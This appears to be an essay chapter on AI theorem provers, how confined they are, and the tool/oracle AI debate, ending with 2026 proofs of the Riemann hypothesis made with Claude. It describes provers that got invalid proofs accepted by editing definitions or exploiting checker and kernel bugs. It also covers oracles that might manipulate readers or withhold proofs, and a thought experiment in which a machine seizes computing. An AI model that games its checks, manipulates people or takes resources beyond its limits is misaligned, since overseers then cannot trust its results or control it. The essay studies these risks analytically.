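| OpenProver's workers | checking Lean code, searching Lean's library, storing lemmas | a fixed budget |
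| AlphaProof Nexus | editing marked parts of a Lean file, compiling it, calling AlphaProof | 3,000 rounds per Erdős problem |
| Aristotle | Lean tactics, informal reasoning, running code | a search budget, with varying time to think before each step |
| *OEIS Open*'s agent | a command line, a text editor, Python, algebra software, Lean | time and token limits |

The first three are nearly confined to a checker. AlphaProof Nexus can use another program's computing time by calling AlphaProof, but only on goals in its own proof. Aristotle can run code to find answers and draft proofs, but Harmonic counts a problem as solved only if Lean accepts the result (geometry is handled separately). An agent with a command line can write files, start programs and, unless its network connection is blocked, use the web. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes Numina-Lean-Agent as a general coding agent with Lean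 tools added, so what it can do depends on what its operators allow it to run.

Even a prover that writes only Lean is not automatically isolated from the rest of the computer. Lean is a general programming language, and compiling a Lean file can run code in it. The operators also have to prevent that code from reaching other files or the network. Otherwise, a proof attempt could affect the computer whether or not the proof was correct.

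### Deciding how long to think

Most current language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers train them on problems with checkable answers, which teaches them to abandon a failing approach and try another. In AlphaProof Nexus, Gemini did this on a problem about sums of numbers with restricted digits. AlphaProof proved three of Gemini's four lemmas but failed on the last. Gemini concluded that the lemma was too big and split it into smaller ones, which AlphaProof then proved. Unlike AlphaProof's search, this kind of backtracking doesn't restore an earlier state. The abandoned attempt stays in the model's text and counts toward its limit.

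Aristotle varies how long it thinks before each step. Its developers use this variation to find out which goals benefit from thinking, so they can train it only on reasoning that helped. Aristotle thus learns an approximation of the value of a computation without ever calculating it. Training could also teach a model to always think for as long as it is allowed, if long reasoning helps and nothing penalises it. But a model that prefers to think more can't exceed its limit unless it has some way to obtain more computing. The agent in *OEIS Open* has a tool that reports its remaining time and tokens but can't increase either.

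### Invalid proofs that passed

The checker's verdict is the only thing a confined prover can change outside its own search. Several provers have gotten invalid proofs accepted, usually through a flaw in the software around the kernel.

Kripner and Straka found such a flaw in a program that passes tactics to Lean and returns the results. The program did not use the kernel to check every step, and it accepted 12 invalid proofs from their prover on a standard set of test problems. In one of them, the prover had to show that x = 47/24 follows from an equation involving the function 5x − 12 and its inverse. That answer is right, but the proof has a gap, and Lean rejects it when checking the complete file. Kripner and Straka corrected the program and also check every finished proof separately in Lean.

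A bug in older versions of Lean had a similar effect. The tactic "apply?" searches the library for a theorem that fits the current goal. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) explains that it could report success without proving the goal or triggering the usual warning. At least three of the proofs claimed for the prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on it. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes another attempt by the same prover that looks like an ordinary proof by induction, but whose crucial step tries several legitimate tactics and then uses "apply?" when they fail.

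*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports the clearest case of a prover learning to cheat. During training, the developers checked that each file compiled and that the theorem was unchanged, but the prover could edit everything around the theorem. For example, it could change a definition so that a hard statement became trivial. The prover learned to cheat so well that 1,003 of its 1,024 proofs in one test compiled. After the developers repaired the check and resumed training from an earlier point, only 715 proofs compiled, but more were valid than before.

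The kernel is much harder to fool, but it has also had bugs. According to *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026), AI systems helped people find several in 2026, including one that an AI agent used to prove a contradiction. Lean's developers have fixed them. In these cases, finding a flaw was the task, because people were testing Lean for weaknesses.

Scoring systems less strict than a proof checker have their own weaknesses. Tsoukalas and colleagues looked at the sketches that ranking models had rated highest for problems AlphaProof Nexus failed to solve. Many put the whole difficulty into a single unproved lemma that nearly restated the problem. Some relied on theorems that Gemini wrongly presented as established results. These sketches ranked highly without bringing a proof any closer, and instructing Gemini not to hide the difficulty in a lemma didn't stop it. None of them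 passed as a finished proof, because AlphaProof Nexus counts a proof as finished only when it contains no "sorry".

A correct checker can also accept a proof of the wrong statement. The word "density" was ambiguous in two of the Erdős problems, and AlphaProof Nexus first proved them under an unintended reading. After the researchers corrected the statements, it proved those too. The first proofs were not exploits, because the prover had proved the statements it was given.

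There are enough cases of cheating by provers trained by trial and error that developers should expect some. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* goes further and warns that these provers will find and exploit any loophole that increases their reward. That is too strong, because training can reinforce a trick only after the prover has stumbled on it. A sensible precaution is to check the finished proof again with separate software. The prover in *Reap* (2026) does this by replaying the proof from the beginning and submitting it to Lean's ordinary checks.

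### What a prover gains from an exploit

There is a reasonable case for calling these exploits a kind of power. A contradiction implies every statement, so a prover that can get the checker to accept one can get it to accept anything. Suppose only two of four statements have real proofs, each statement carries a random reward for being accepted, and the prover can submit only one proof. Its best result is worth 2/3 on average without the exploit and 4/5 with it. The exploit is useful for almost any goal of this kind, as instrumental convergence would lead us to expect of a valuable resource.

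But this does not explain why a prover uses an exploit. The prover has one statement to prove and receives a reward of 1 if the checker accepts its proof. If it has a 10% chance of finding a real proof and the exploit always works, its expected reward is 0.1 for attempting a real proof and 1 for using the exploit. We don't need to average over other goals to see why training favours the exploit. The run ends once the checker accepts the invalid proof, and the prover can no longer explore other branches, so a system trying to keep its options open would have a reason to delay submitting it. Using an exploit on a single problem therefore neither keeps options open nor seeks power. The prover is maximising its score, as AlphaZero does when it delivers checkmate, but the prover's score fails to measure what its developers wanted.

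Training on many problems complicates the answer, because a trick that works on thousands of statements is rewarded each time, and the prover becomes able to get many more statements accepted. That is a gain in power by the measure that counts only the policies an agent has found. But the training procedure rewarded each accepted proof separately, not the wider range of statements the prover could get accepted. The repair in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* fits this explanation, because cheating largely disappeared once it was no longer rewarded. This evidence is limited, though, because the developers resumed from an earlier stage of training, so the repaired prover may never have learned to cheat as thoroughly.

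A better test would leave the flaw in place but make it useless for the current problem. Suppose a prover could spend half of its budget altering the checker to accept invalid proofs of later problems, with no reward for doing so now. A prover that maximises its score on the current problem would have no reason to do this. If a prover did it anyway, across many different problems, it would be giving up reward to gain control over future verdicts, and it would be fair to call that power-seeking.

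## An oracle that may output only proofs

A prover that does not tamper with its checker can still affect the world in one way, through the people who read its answers. A mathematician may publish a proof it finds, or an engineer may install a program it has proved correct. Its output is therefore an actuator, whose effect depends on what the prover may output and what people do with it. A system that only answers questions is called an *oracle*, and AI safety researchers have long debated whether one could be safe.

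### Calculating without executing

Holden Karnofsky (2012), then a director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished AI systems that work as *tools* from those that work as *agents*. Both calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given a set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it with its likely consequences and some alternatives, and leaves the decision to the user.

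Karnofsky's example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and shows the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky saw no reason such a program would trick the driver, and he thought a very general AI could work the same way.

Some people had objected that a tool might do something dangerous to collect data for its scores. He replied that a tool takes its data as fixed, apart perhaps from a few simple and safe ways of collecting more. If other data would help, its output can recommend collecting them and explain why, but the program has no action that collects them.

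Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute that Karnofsky was criticising, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that displaying a result is harder than it sounds. The full reason for a move by the chess computer Deep Blue is a tree of billions of move sequences, which nobody can read. A tool's designers therefore need a rule for selecting which explanation it shows. If the rule is to choose whichever explanation leads to the best result, a false explanation may score higher than a true one. Yudkowsky also denied that most software works like Google Maps. Computers reallocate memory without their users' approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds.

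The organiser of an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) suggested a way around part of this problem. Suppose the user wants paperclips. A tool can search for the plan that would produce the most paperclips if she followed it, or for the message that would lead to the most paperclips if she read it. Say plan X would produce 1,000 paperclips but sounds so bad that there is only a 1% chance she will follow it, while plan Y would produce 500 and has an 80% chance. A search that scores plans as if she will follow them ranks X higher, by 1,000 paperclips to 500. A search that scores the effect of showing her the plan ranks Y higher, by an expected 400 paperclips to 10.

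Both programs print a plan on a screen, but being persuasive can raise the score only in the program that scores the effect of its message. To know whether a display-only system selects for effects in the world, we have to look at how it scores its outputs as well as what it is connected to.

### Bostrom's two replies

In chapter 10 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers a programmer who writes a formal test of success and leaves a very powerful search program to find something that passes. Bostrom sees two places where trouble could start.

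One danger is that the search may find a solution that passes the test but that nobody intended. A user who carries it out may cause a catastrophe, even though the program only reported it. This requires no power-seeking by the search, because the fault is in the test of success.

Stuart Armstrong develops this reply in *Tools versus agents*. An effective plan for a large goal would probably be a long list of innocent-looking steps, such as funding a certain laboratory or emailing a certain politician. The user would have to rely on the program's summary, which she couldn't judge without understanding the plan. People would also abandon a plan once it started to look bad, making it less effective, so a search for effective plans favours plans that nobody will want to stop.

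Another post, *Tools want to become agents* (2014), points out that the user's resources include the AI itself. For almost any goal, one of the best plans may therefore be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This is instrumental convergence among candidate plans, much as many different travel plans include a trip to the airport. It depends on the user asking for plans, since a proof of a given theorem has no place for recommendations to the reader.

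Danger can also arise from how the program runs its search. A sophisticated program may plan which areas to explore first, what data to gather and how to use the available computing power. It scores these work plans by how likely they are to produce a solution in time. Bostrom suggests that it may come across a plan that begins with getting more computing resources and removing anyone who might interrupt it. Carrying out this plan may cause a catastrophe.

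A plan for using the available computing contains only computations. The argument gets from there to action in the outside world in two moves. First, the list of possible steps grows to include a different kind of step, one that would get more computing. Then something carries out that step.

The small proof search shows how much depends on the second move. Suppose it has two inspections left for its four leaves, so its chance of finding the proof is 1/2. Now let it spend one inspection on a request for two more. If someone grants the request, it has three inspections and a 3/4 chance of success. If nobody does, it has one inspection and a 1/4 chance. When the probability of a grant is q, asking leads to success with probability

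1/4 + q/2,

which is better than not asking only if q is above 1/2. In a sealed search q is 0, and a program that plans its work well never asks. If a job scheduler grants every request, the same program with the same scoring rule always asks.

Bostrom's conclusion follows if three things are true: the program's work plans can include outside actions, the program can predict that these actions would help, and it has a channel for carrying them out. He accepts that the prediction is demanding, since a plan to take over the world would probably require a model of the world at least as rich as an adult human's. But asking a scheduler for another machine requires very little knowledge. In the models discussed with the game programs, which treat computation as a decision problem, the program can only compute or stop, so the first condition fails.

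A participant in the reading group objected that an ordinary constraint solver, the kind of program that colours maps, shows no such tendency. He could pause it at any point and predict its next steps exactly, even without knowing the final answer. He suspected that only searches too opaque to inspect, such as those using neural networks, could produce agents internally.

He seems right about constraint solvers, but transparency is probably not the main reason. AlphaProof uses a large neural network that nobody fully understands, and it still has no tactic that requests another chip. Conversely, a program could follow Bostrom's work plan if it had a line of code that rents servers, even if that line were easy to read. Transparency mainly helps people find out which actions a program can take.

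Another participant raised a case that the solver does not cover, in which the candidates are programs and a search might find one that is an agent. This matters most when the search runs its candidates to score them, because a candidate can then act before anyone has approved it. A constraint solver colouring a map of Australia never runs its candidates and only checks whether neighbouring regions share a colour.

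### Choices inside a computation

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will not limit themselves to tool AIs, partly for economic reasons. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the system's speed, so the owner will be tempted to remove the overseer.

The rest of Gwern's case is that choosing actions makes a program better at thinking. He gives a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because it can act as a tool by only communicating. The POWER formula relies on the same logic, since an extra option can't lower the value of the best one. The proof holds only if the agent has learned when to leave its extra options alone, which Gwern lists as an assumption, and the POWER formula has the same weakness.

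His evidence comes from the many choices that programs can make while they compute, train or gather data. Only some of these choices affect anything outside the program:

| Choice | What it changes | Effect outside |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts of the input to examine | the current calculation | none |
| How long to compute | the current calculation | none within a fixed budget |
| What to keep in a memory built for one problem | the program's memory | none |
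| What to look up on the internet | messages to other computers | yes |
| Which stored examples to train on, and how strongly | the network's weights | none until someone uses the network |
| Which new examples people should label | other people's work | yes |
| Which network designs to try | a new network | depends on whose computers it uses |
| Which experiments to run | whatever the experiment studies | yes |

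Gwern groups memory with the internet, since his category of actions "internal to a computation" includes access to the external environment. This makes sense for predicting how well a program will perform, because a fact may be equally useful whether it comes from the program's memory or from a website. But only the internet look-up needs a channel to other people's machines. He also quotes a list of computing tasks that programs could learn to manage, including cooling data centres and scheduling jobs, which for a whole data centre means deciding whose work has to wait.

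Gwern denies that there is any hard boundary between an algorithm and its environment. He describes many layers between the core of the algorithm and the furthest part of the world, and says an algorithm can do more as it learns to model and control more of them. His main example, like Karnofsky's, is Google Maps, which he calls a "secret agent". So many drivers follow its directions that they change the traffic, sometimes for the worse, and their movements supply its next data. If Google also keeps whichever version of the program people use most, its effects on people help determine what it displays.

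This is a good reply to the idea that a display has no effects, and it means we have to count drivers among the program's actuators. But choices inside a computation are not necessarily small steps towards control of the world. A network that learns to examine the important part of a photograph gets no closer to controlling the cooling system. It can reach another layer only if someone provides a connection or the program finds a way through, and using its own memory better does neither. Gwern does give a strong reason to expect people to keep adding connections, which is that connections make programs more useful. Some provers in 2026 already have a command line, which partly supports this.

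### Alice and Bob

Yudkowsky also wrote a dialogue in which Alice keeps restricting an oracle until Bob can find nothing wrong with it. Alice starts with an AI that only answers questions. Bob replies that its safety depends on the designers' ability to give it exactly that goal. He adds that an oracle may not be worth having. If people ask it how to build a system that acts in the world, they might as well have built that system directly, and the oracle's answer is no easier to make safe.

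Alice puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robot arms and a single radio link. When Bob worries about physical side effects, she runs the program inside several layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware. He worries that the program could manipulate the people who read its answers, so she limits the answer to a few bits and releases it at a fixed time. She plans to ask which of two policies would better protect the world from dangerous AI. Bob says she can't trust the answer, because if the designers got the goals wrong, the system can choose whichever answer leads to the future it prefers.

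Her final design is the *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, named after the standard axioms of set theory. People choose the theorems in advance. The system outputs a proof from the axioms, and a verifier checks it and outputs a single bit, 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if not. Thermite then destroys the verifier. Bob agrees that the complete system might work but says it is now useless.

Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, is provable. Bob asks how that would save the world. He concedes that the oracle might advance some fields of mathematics by decades, but he says it would advance his own field, AI safety research, by perhaps a week or a month, because most of the work there is finding the right theorems to prove. Alice then proposes that the oracle suggest theorems too, such as the outline of an AI design. Bob objects that this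 would restore a rich output channel, with many ways to influence how people build future AI.

A commenter on *Tools versus agents* had proposed a similar "Math Oracle" that restricts what goes in rather than what comes out. It receives only some axioms, a target statement, its own code and a description of an idealised computer. Its operators reset it after every problem, so it can't accumulate knowledge between runs. Its score is 1 divided by the number of steps the idealised computer takes to reach the right output, so faster machines in the real world would not improve it. Another commenter replied, much like Bob, that a system limited to abstract mathematics would be useful but would not change the world.

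After the mathematics of 2026, it is hard to call such an oracle "useless" in the ordinary sense of the word. AlphaProof Nexus settled dozens of open problems, even though people had chosen the statements in advance. A single bit can also be enough for a practical decision. If engineers specify exactly what a program must never do, the claim that it never does so is a preset theorem, and they can decide whether to install the program from the verifier's answer alone.

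Bob's argument about finding the right theorems is stronger. Researchers had to correct the two ambiguously worded Erdős problems themselves, and a better prover would not have done it for them. The successful systems are also much less restricted than Alice's oracle. They invent lemmas, and people read the finished proofs, often hoping to learn a new method, which they could not do if a verifier reported only "valid".

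Bob, though, is using a stricter standard, which is whether the oracle would prevent a catastrophe caused by some other AI. A faster supply of proofs doesn't obviously do that, and none of the results from 2026 shows that it would. It seems that a proof-only oracle would have been very valuable to mathematics, and that its value for AI safety depends on how much of the problem people can turn into precise theorems.

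### The power of one bit

We can measure how much control the bit provides by moving to the world-level description. Suppose that a system can choose among k outputs, and that each leads to a different lasting outcome. Let the rewards for these outcomes be independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The highest reward is below x only if all k rewards are, which has probability xᵏ. Its average is therefore

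1 − 1/(k + 1) = k/(k + 1),

and this is the system's POWER, at any discount rate above 0 and below 1.

| Freely chosen bits | Outcomes | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 4 | 4/5 |
| 3 | 8 | 8/9 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024/1,025 |

One bit raises POWER from a bystander's 1/2 to 2/3, a third of the way to the maximum of 1. This would apply to Alice's earlier plan, in which the oracle picks one of two policies and people adopt it.

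A book can contain instructions that ten bits can't, but POWER hardly changes between the two because no reward in this calculation can exceed 1, so the later rows should not reassure anyone. The numbers also don't measure how good or bad the outcomes are for people. For example, one bit that determines whether a war starts matters more than a thousand that set the colours of a screen.

The system's POWER depends on the number of different outcomes it can reach, and the verifier reduces that number. The verifier outputs 1 for any valid proof, however long or strange, and 0 for anything else. If the preset theorem has no proof, a sound verifier always outputs 0, and the system's POWER is 1/2. If the system can find a proof, it can submit or withhold it, so its POWER is 2/3. In neither case can the system make people believe that an unprovable statement has a proof.

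The reduction is larger with several theorems. Ten freely chosen bits allow 1,024 answers. If people preset ten theorems and the system can prove only three, it can submit or withhold each of the three proofs, which allows eight answers. Its control, measured by empowerment, falls from 10 bits to 3, provided that each answer leads to a different outcome.

This advantage depends on hiding the proof. A theorem may have thousands of valid proofs, and the verifier accepts all of them, so it doesn't limit which one the oracle chooses. A reader who sees the proof may be influenced by details unrelated to its validity. Publishing the proof makes the oracle useful to mathematicians, but it also reopens most of the channel that Alice had closed.

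The people who receive the bit have to be careful with a 0, which may mean that the theorem has no proof, that the system failed to find one, or that the system withheld it. If they treat a 0 as no information and act as they would have without the oracle, withholding a proof only leaves the world as it was.

### Having a choice and using it

A prover that scores only proofs doesn't use this choice. It submits a valid proof whenever it finds one, whatever people do next. If we again assign random rewards to the two outcomes in the world, this policy earns an average reward of 1/2, the same as a bystander. To earn 2/3, the prover would have to withhold its proof in half of the cases. Swapping people's responses to a 1 and a 0, like swapping the wires in the workshop, would not change the prover's output.

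Whether the oracle submits a proof it has found can depend on how designers score it across questions. Bostrom warns that an oracle whose goal is accuracy on *all* the questions it will ever receive has a reason to get people to ask easier ones. Suppose each proved theorem scores 1. After a success, people send ten hard theorems, each with a 10% chance of being proved, and after a failure they send ten easy ones, each with a 90% chance. A search that maximizes its total score over every theorem withholds the first proof, because its expected total is 0 + 9 = 9 if it withholds and 1 + 1 = 2 if it submits. A search that maximizes only its score on the current theorem submits the proof, since submitting scores 1 and withholding scores 0.

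Bostrom's remedy is to load one question in advance, have the system stop as soon as it answers, and reset it before the next question. He would also limit it to a fixed number of computing steps. The current output then can't affect any later score, so using the output bit to influence people wouldn't improve the system's score.

That reasoning holds only if the system scores only the current proof. Designers can inspect a scoring rule they write by hand. If they train a large network instead, they know which proofs they rewarded but can't be certain what the network has come to select for, which was Bob's first objection. If they are wrong about this, the verifier limits the damage because it treats a proof the same way whatever the prover was selecting for. They still have to get the verifier right, and the bugs found in Lean's kernel in 2026 suggest that even this much smaller program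 needs a lot of checking.

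## A machine asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis

Alice asks her oracle whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable. The hypothesis also appears in one of the best-known stories about dangerous AI, in which a machine told to prove it turns the planet into computers to improve its chances. Russell and Norvig's textbook credits the idea to Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at MIT. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, has recalled a version in which the machine's task was to play chess.

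In 1859 Bernhard Riemann posed a hypothesis about the zeta function, a function of complex numbers closely linked to the primes. He proposed that all its zeros, apart from some that mathematicians already understood, lie on a single vertical line. If they do, the primes are spread along the number line about as evenly as they could be. In November 2026 a mathematician working with an AI model proved the hypothesis, so we can now compare the story with a real case.

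### Four premises

Yudkowsky named the story the "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe" in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). In his version, the machine converts all the matter in the solar system into *computronium*, matter arranged for computing, and exterminates humanity along the way.

A machine whose final goal is to help people might pursue the proof as a step towards that goal and fail to foresee how converting the solar system would harm them. Yudkowsky thought this unlikely, because even a crude check on how many grams of matter an action affects could prompt the machine to think harder about the consequences. He also expected that a machine clever enough to convert the solar system would notice the harm, and that its designers would see many smaller mistakes in the laboratory first.

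Alternatively, the designers might make the proof the final goal, which he considered extraordinarily reckless. People want a proof for some further purpose, and somebody has to be alive to read it. A machine whose only goal is the proof lacks that context.

Bostrom retold the story in *Superintelligence*, and Turner and colleagues mention Minsky's machine in their paper on power-seeking. The argument needs four premises:

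- More computing raises the machine's chance of finding a proof.
- The machine can obtain more computing.
- It chooses actions by how much they raise that chance.
- Nothing else that it values counts against taking the computing.

None of these requires the machine to hate people or to want power for its own sake. The gain doesn't have to be large either. Suppose the machine has a 99.9% chance of finding a proof with its own computers and a 99.99% chance if it also takes over a hospital's. If it scores actions only by the chance of a proof, it takes the hospital's computers for a gain of 0.09 percentage points. Yudkowsky makes the same point about the solar system. Converting all of it might add very little, but a machine would still do it if none of its goals took account of what is already there.

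Suppose the designers subtract one percentage point whenever the machine takes something without permission. It then leaves the hospital alone. But if its own computers gave it only a 10% chance and the hospital's would raise that to 60%, the same penalty would be much too small. So a machine has to value something besides the proof enough to outweigh the largest gain that extra computing could bring.

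A chess program can nearly always use more computing to play slightly better, but a proof is finished once the machine has found it. Yudkowsky points out that a machine with a goal of this kind no longer needs to exist after achieving it. If it expects to finish within an hour, it has little reason to spend a century rebuilding the solar system. This is only partly reassuring, because if the hypothesis is false, a machine told to prove it can never finish. A machine that is never completely certain of its proof could also keep collecting computers to check it, as Bostrom argues about a machine that has to make a million paperclips and keeps recounting them.

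### Where a sealed search differs

Three of the four premises are true of a sealed search, but it can't obtain more computing. It would still benefit from more, and it chooses its computations by their chance of leading to a proof. Its score takes no account of people, so it doesn't penalize harming them. In that respect a simple theorem prover is no better than Minsky's machine, and its safety depends on what its operators connect it to.

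Minsky's machine has a single goal, and it collects computers because it doesn't yet know what proof to write. The power-seeking theorems are not the best explanation of this behavior, just as they weren't for the small proof search.

### The attempt in August

In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked an unreleased research version of its model Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. He let Claude choose the mathematical approach. Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, none of which worked, and Sumner told it to try again.

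Claude then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, other instances of the model that each worked on part of the task. Together they ran 2,400 shell commands (text instructions to a computer's operating system), wrote hundreds of Python scripts, ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros, and reviewed one another's work. Over the two sessions, the system produced 31 million tokens, or short pieces of text. Sumner's messages were mostly encouragement, such as "keep going".

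Claude improved a result related to the Riemann hypothesis but didn't prove the hypothesis itself. Mathematicians had previously shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised that minimum to 67.2%. It combined a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri with recent papers that had made a 1973 technique usable without assuming the hypothesis. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians studied the proof, two outside experts examined the paper, and Claude worked with another member of staff to formalize the argument in Lean. Anthropic did not expect the method to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, the problem was no closer to a solution than a week earlier.

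Claude's search had access to the outside world. Claude could run programs, and its subagents downloaded 54 papers to check that nobody had already found the result. Of everything in the account, starting subagents comes closest to obtaining computers, since about 60 instances of a model use much more computing than one. But subagents are an ordinary feature of Claude Code, the software Sumner was using, so people had made this computing available. Anthropic does not explain how Claude arrived at about 60 subagents or what limits applied.

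A machine that judged every action by whether it helped prove the Riemann hypothesis would have had little reason to do much of what Claude did. It would not have needed encouragement to continue when computing was free, and it would have had no reason to offer to write a paper about a different result or to recommend that a human number theorist check that result. This is fairly good evidence that Claude was not single-minded about the proof, but weaker evidence about what it would have done if it had run short of computing and found a way to take more.

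In its account, Anthropic does not report any attempt by Claude to get more computing than it had, but it also does not state that there was none or that anyone checked. A company announcing a theorem might not mention such an attempt, especially a minor one. Anthropic also published detailed transcripts, which are a much better place to look.

### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, one of the two Anthropic mathematicians who had studied the August result, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He published it as a Lean library of about 17 million lines, with a four-page note. The newsletter Understanding AI estimates that the library contains more Lean code than people had ever written.

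The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, announced full confidence in the proof, in a statement reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026). They confirmed that Mathlib states the hypothesis correctly, that Alpöge's files compile, that his theorem is exactly Mathlib's, and that the proof is valid. Several independent checkers accepted it, including two that have been proved, based on set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof. The checkers worked from an inert export, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered with them. Together these precautions guard against the main ways checkers had been fooled before, such as altered definitions, flaws in the surrounding software and bugs in the kernel.

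Alpöge's argument derives from a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement in a simpler part of mathematics. Stepanov bounded the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial that has every solution as a repeated zero. If the polynomial has degree d and each solution is a zero m times over, there are at most d/m solutions. But finding repeated zeros requires derivatives, which have no obvious equivalent for whole numbers.

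The substitute was a long chain of transformations called *theta lifts*, each of which stands in for one repetition of a zero. For a weighted sum over the primes and their powers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, which is also roughly the size of the error that the Riemann hypothesis allows in such a sum. Alpöge gives this suggestion as an example of what amazed him, in a passage quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

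Alpöge's timeline of the work starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November. He writes that he put himself and Claude on the track of combining two ideas from a simpler problem and guided them to the right setting for the real one, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts that Claude worked out. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he took his description of those parts from a machine-written summary and warned that it might make no sense.

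The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects mathematicians' reactions. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof without fully understanding it, and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University complained that the proof does not explain why the hypothesis is true. James Maynard, a Fields medalist, thought it could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understand it. Steven Strogatz of Cornell described Alpöge and Claude as a very skilled jockey on a very fast horse.

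That seems a fair description of the division of labour. Claude did work that Alpöge could not yet have done himself, but a mathematician who knew the field chose the direction, partly on the basis of another company's discovery. Minsky's machine is left to work on the hypothesis alone and has to decide for itself what would help.

### Would a planet of computers have helped?

Computers can check zeros of the zeta function one at a time, but there are infinitely many. Checking might eventually turn up a zero off the critical line, which would disprove the hypothesis. But if the hypothesis is true, a solar system of computers could check zeros forever without proving it.

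Searching blindly through possible proofs would not have worked either. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version of the proof that Claude had helped them cut to about 76,000 lines. Even if a prover had only two choices for each line, far fewer than it would really have, there would be about 10²²⁸⁷⁸ possible proofs of that length. If each of the roughly 10⁵⁷ atoms in the solar system tested 10²⁰ proofs per second for more than twice the present age of the universe, they would test about 10⁹⁵ proofs in total, enough to cover proofs of roughly 315 lines.

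More computing therefore helps only if the machine has a good way to choose what to try. If each of a model's ideas has an independent one-in-a-million chance of leading to a proof, 650 ideas give it a 0.065% chance and a million give it a 63% chance. But if the model can't come up with the necessary idea, a million attempts are no better than 650. In the autumn, some of the necessary ideas came from Alpöge and from OpenAI's result, and a larger computer would not necessarily have replaced them.

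A defender of the thought experiment could reply that a machine with enough computers could use them to train better models, which might have better ideas. So more computing probably does raise the chance of a proof in the long run, though much less directly than in the story.

The shortened proof is a small example of computing making a difference. An outside developer, whose comments appear in IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, was about 70% of the way to his own shorter version when Anthropic's came out. He had been using a single agent on a $100 subscription, because subagents used up his weekly allowance too fast. He blamed his defeat on Anthropic's engineers having far larger allowances and as many subagents as they liked. He may be right, though they also had a different model, and in either case people decided how much computing each side had.

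IT之家 also reports that the original proof took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, while the 76,000-line version takes one to two hours on a 12-core computer. These are times for compiling existing proofs, so they don't show what finding the proofs required.

### What the two attempts tested

The events of 2026 tested the four premises very unevenly. They gave some information about whether computing helps, but almost none about whether an AI system would take computing against people's wishes, because people supplied the computers in both cases and steered the November work closely. We also cannot learn from a four-page note about number theory whether Claude tried to obtain more computing in October and November, because such a note would be unlikely to mention an attempt even if there had been one.

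Giving a system plenty of computing may also hide a tendency to seek more. A machine that scores actions only by the chance of a proof would still seek every computer it didn't have, but one that also places a small value on staying within its limits might never have enough reason to break them. To test how strongly a model keeps to its limits, researchers would have to give it a hard problem, too little computing to solve it, and a working way to get more that its instructions forbid. They could then repeat the test with a problem for which extra computing was useless. If the model broke the rule only when doing so would help, that would be good evidence that it was choosing actions by their chance of success.

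Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that even if a subgoal is useful for most goals, a particular system won't necessarily pursue it. A machine that values people enough would leave the solar system alone, even though converting it would help with almost every other goal. By this argument, a harmless proof by Claude is not evidence against the thought experiment, which is about a machine with different values. It refutes only the cruder claim that any AI system capable of proving the Riemann hypothesis would have to take over its surroundings to do it, and the thought experiment was never a good argument for that claim.

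### A warning sign or a narrow skill

Yudkowsky's reaction in November was about capability. He called the Riemann hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as the "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. He compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of uranium at 15% enrichment, which isn't weapons-grade, though the same production line might soon make uranium that is. As thezvi quotes him, he expects the methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, which unfortunately includes building AI.

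The speed of the advance partly supports him. Thirty-five days before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested that a proof might come in 2050, and a week before it, forecasters still expected one around 2035. Professional forecasters had also given only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year, according to Understanding AI. People who relied on such forecasts to decide when to prepare would have had almost no warning.

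Alternatively, Understanding AI suggests that the intelligence behind the proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. AI models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. The newsletter leaves the question open but grants that proving the hypothesis resembles the mathematical work involved in improving AI models.

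Both readings are compatible with rapid progress on tasks that a computer can check and slower progress on the rest. A model can use Lean to check repeatedly and exactly whether a proof is right, but a couple can't hold a thousand weddings to find out which seating plan works. The readings differ over how much of what matters a computer can check. Yudkowsky's concern is well founded for AI research itself, since a program can measure whether a change makes a model train faster or score better on a test. It is much less clear from a proof in number theory whether the skill extends to persuading people or running a factory.

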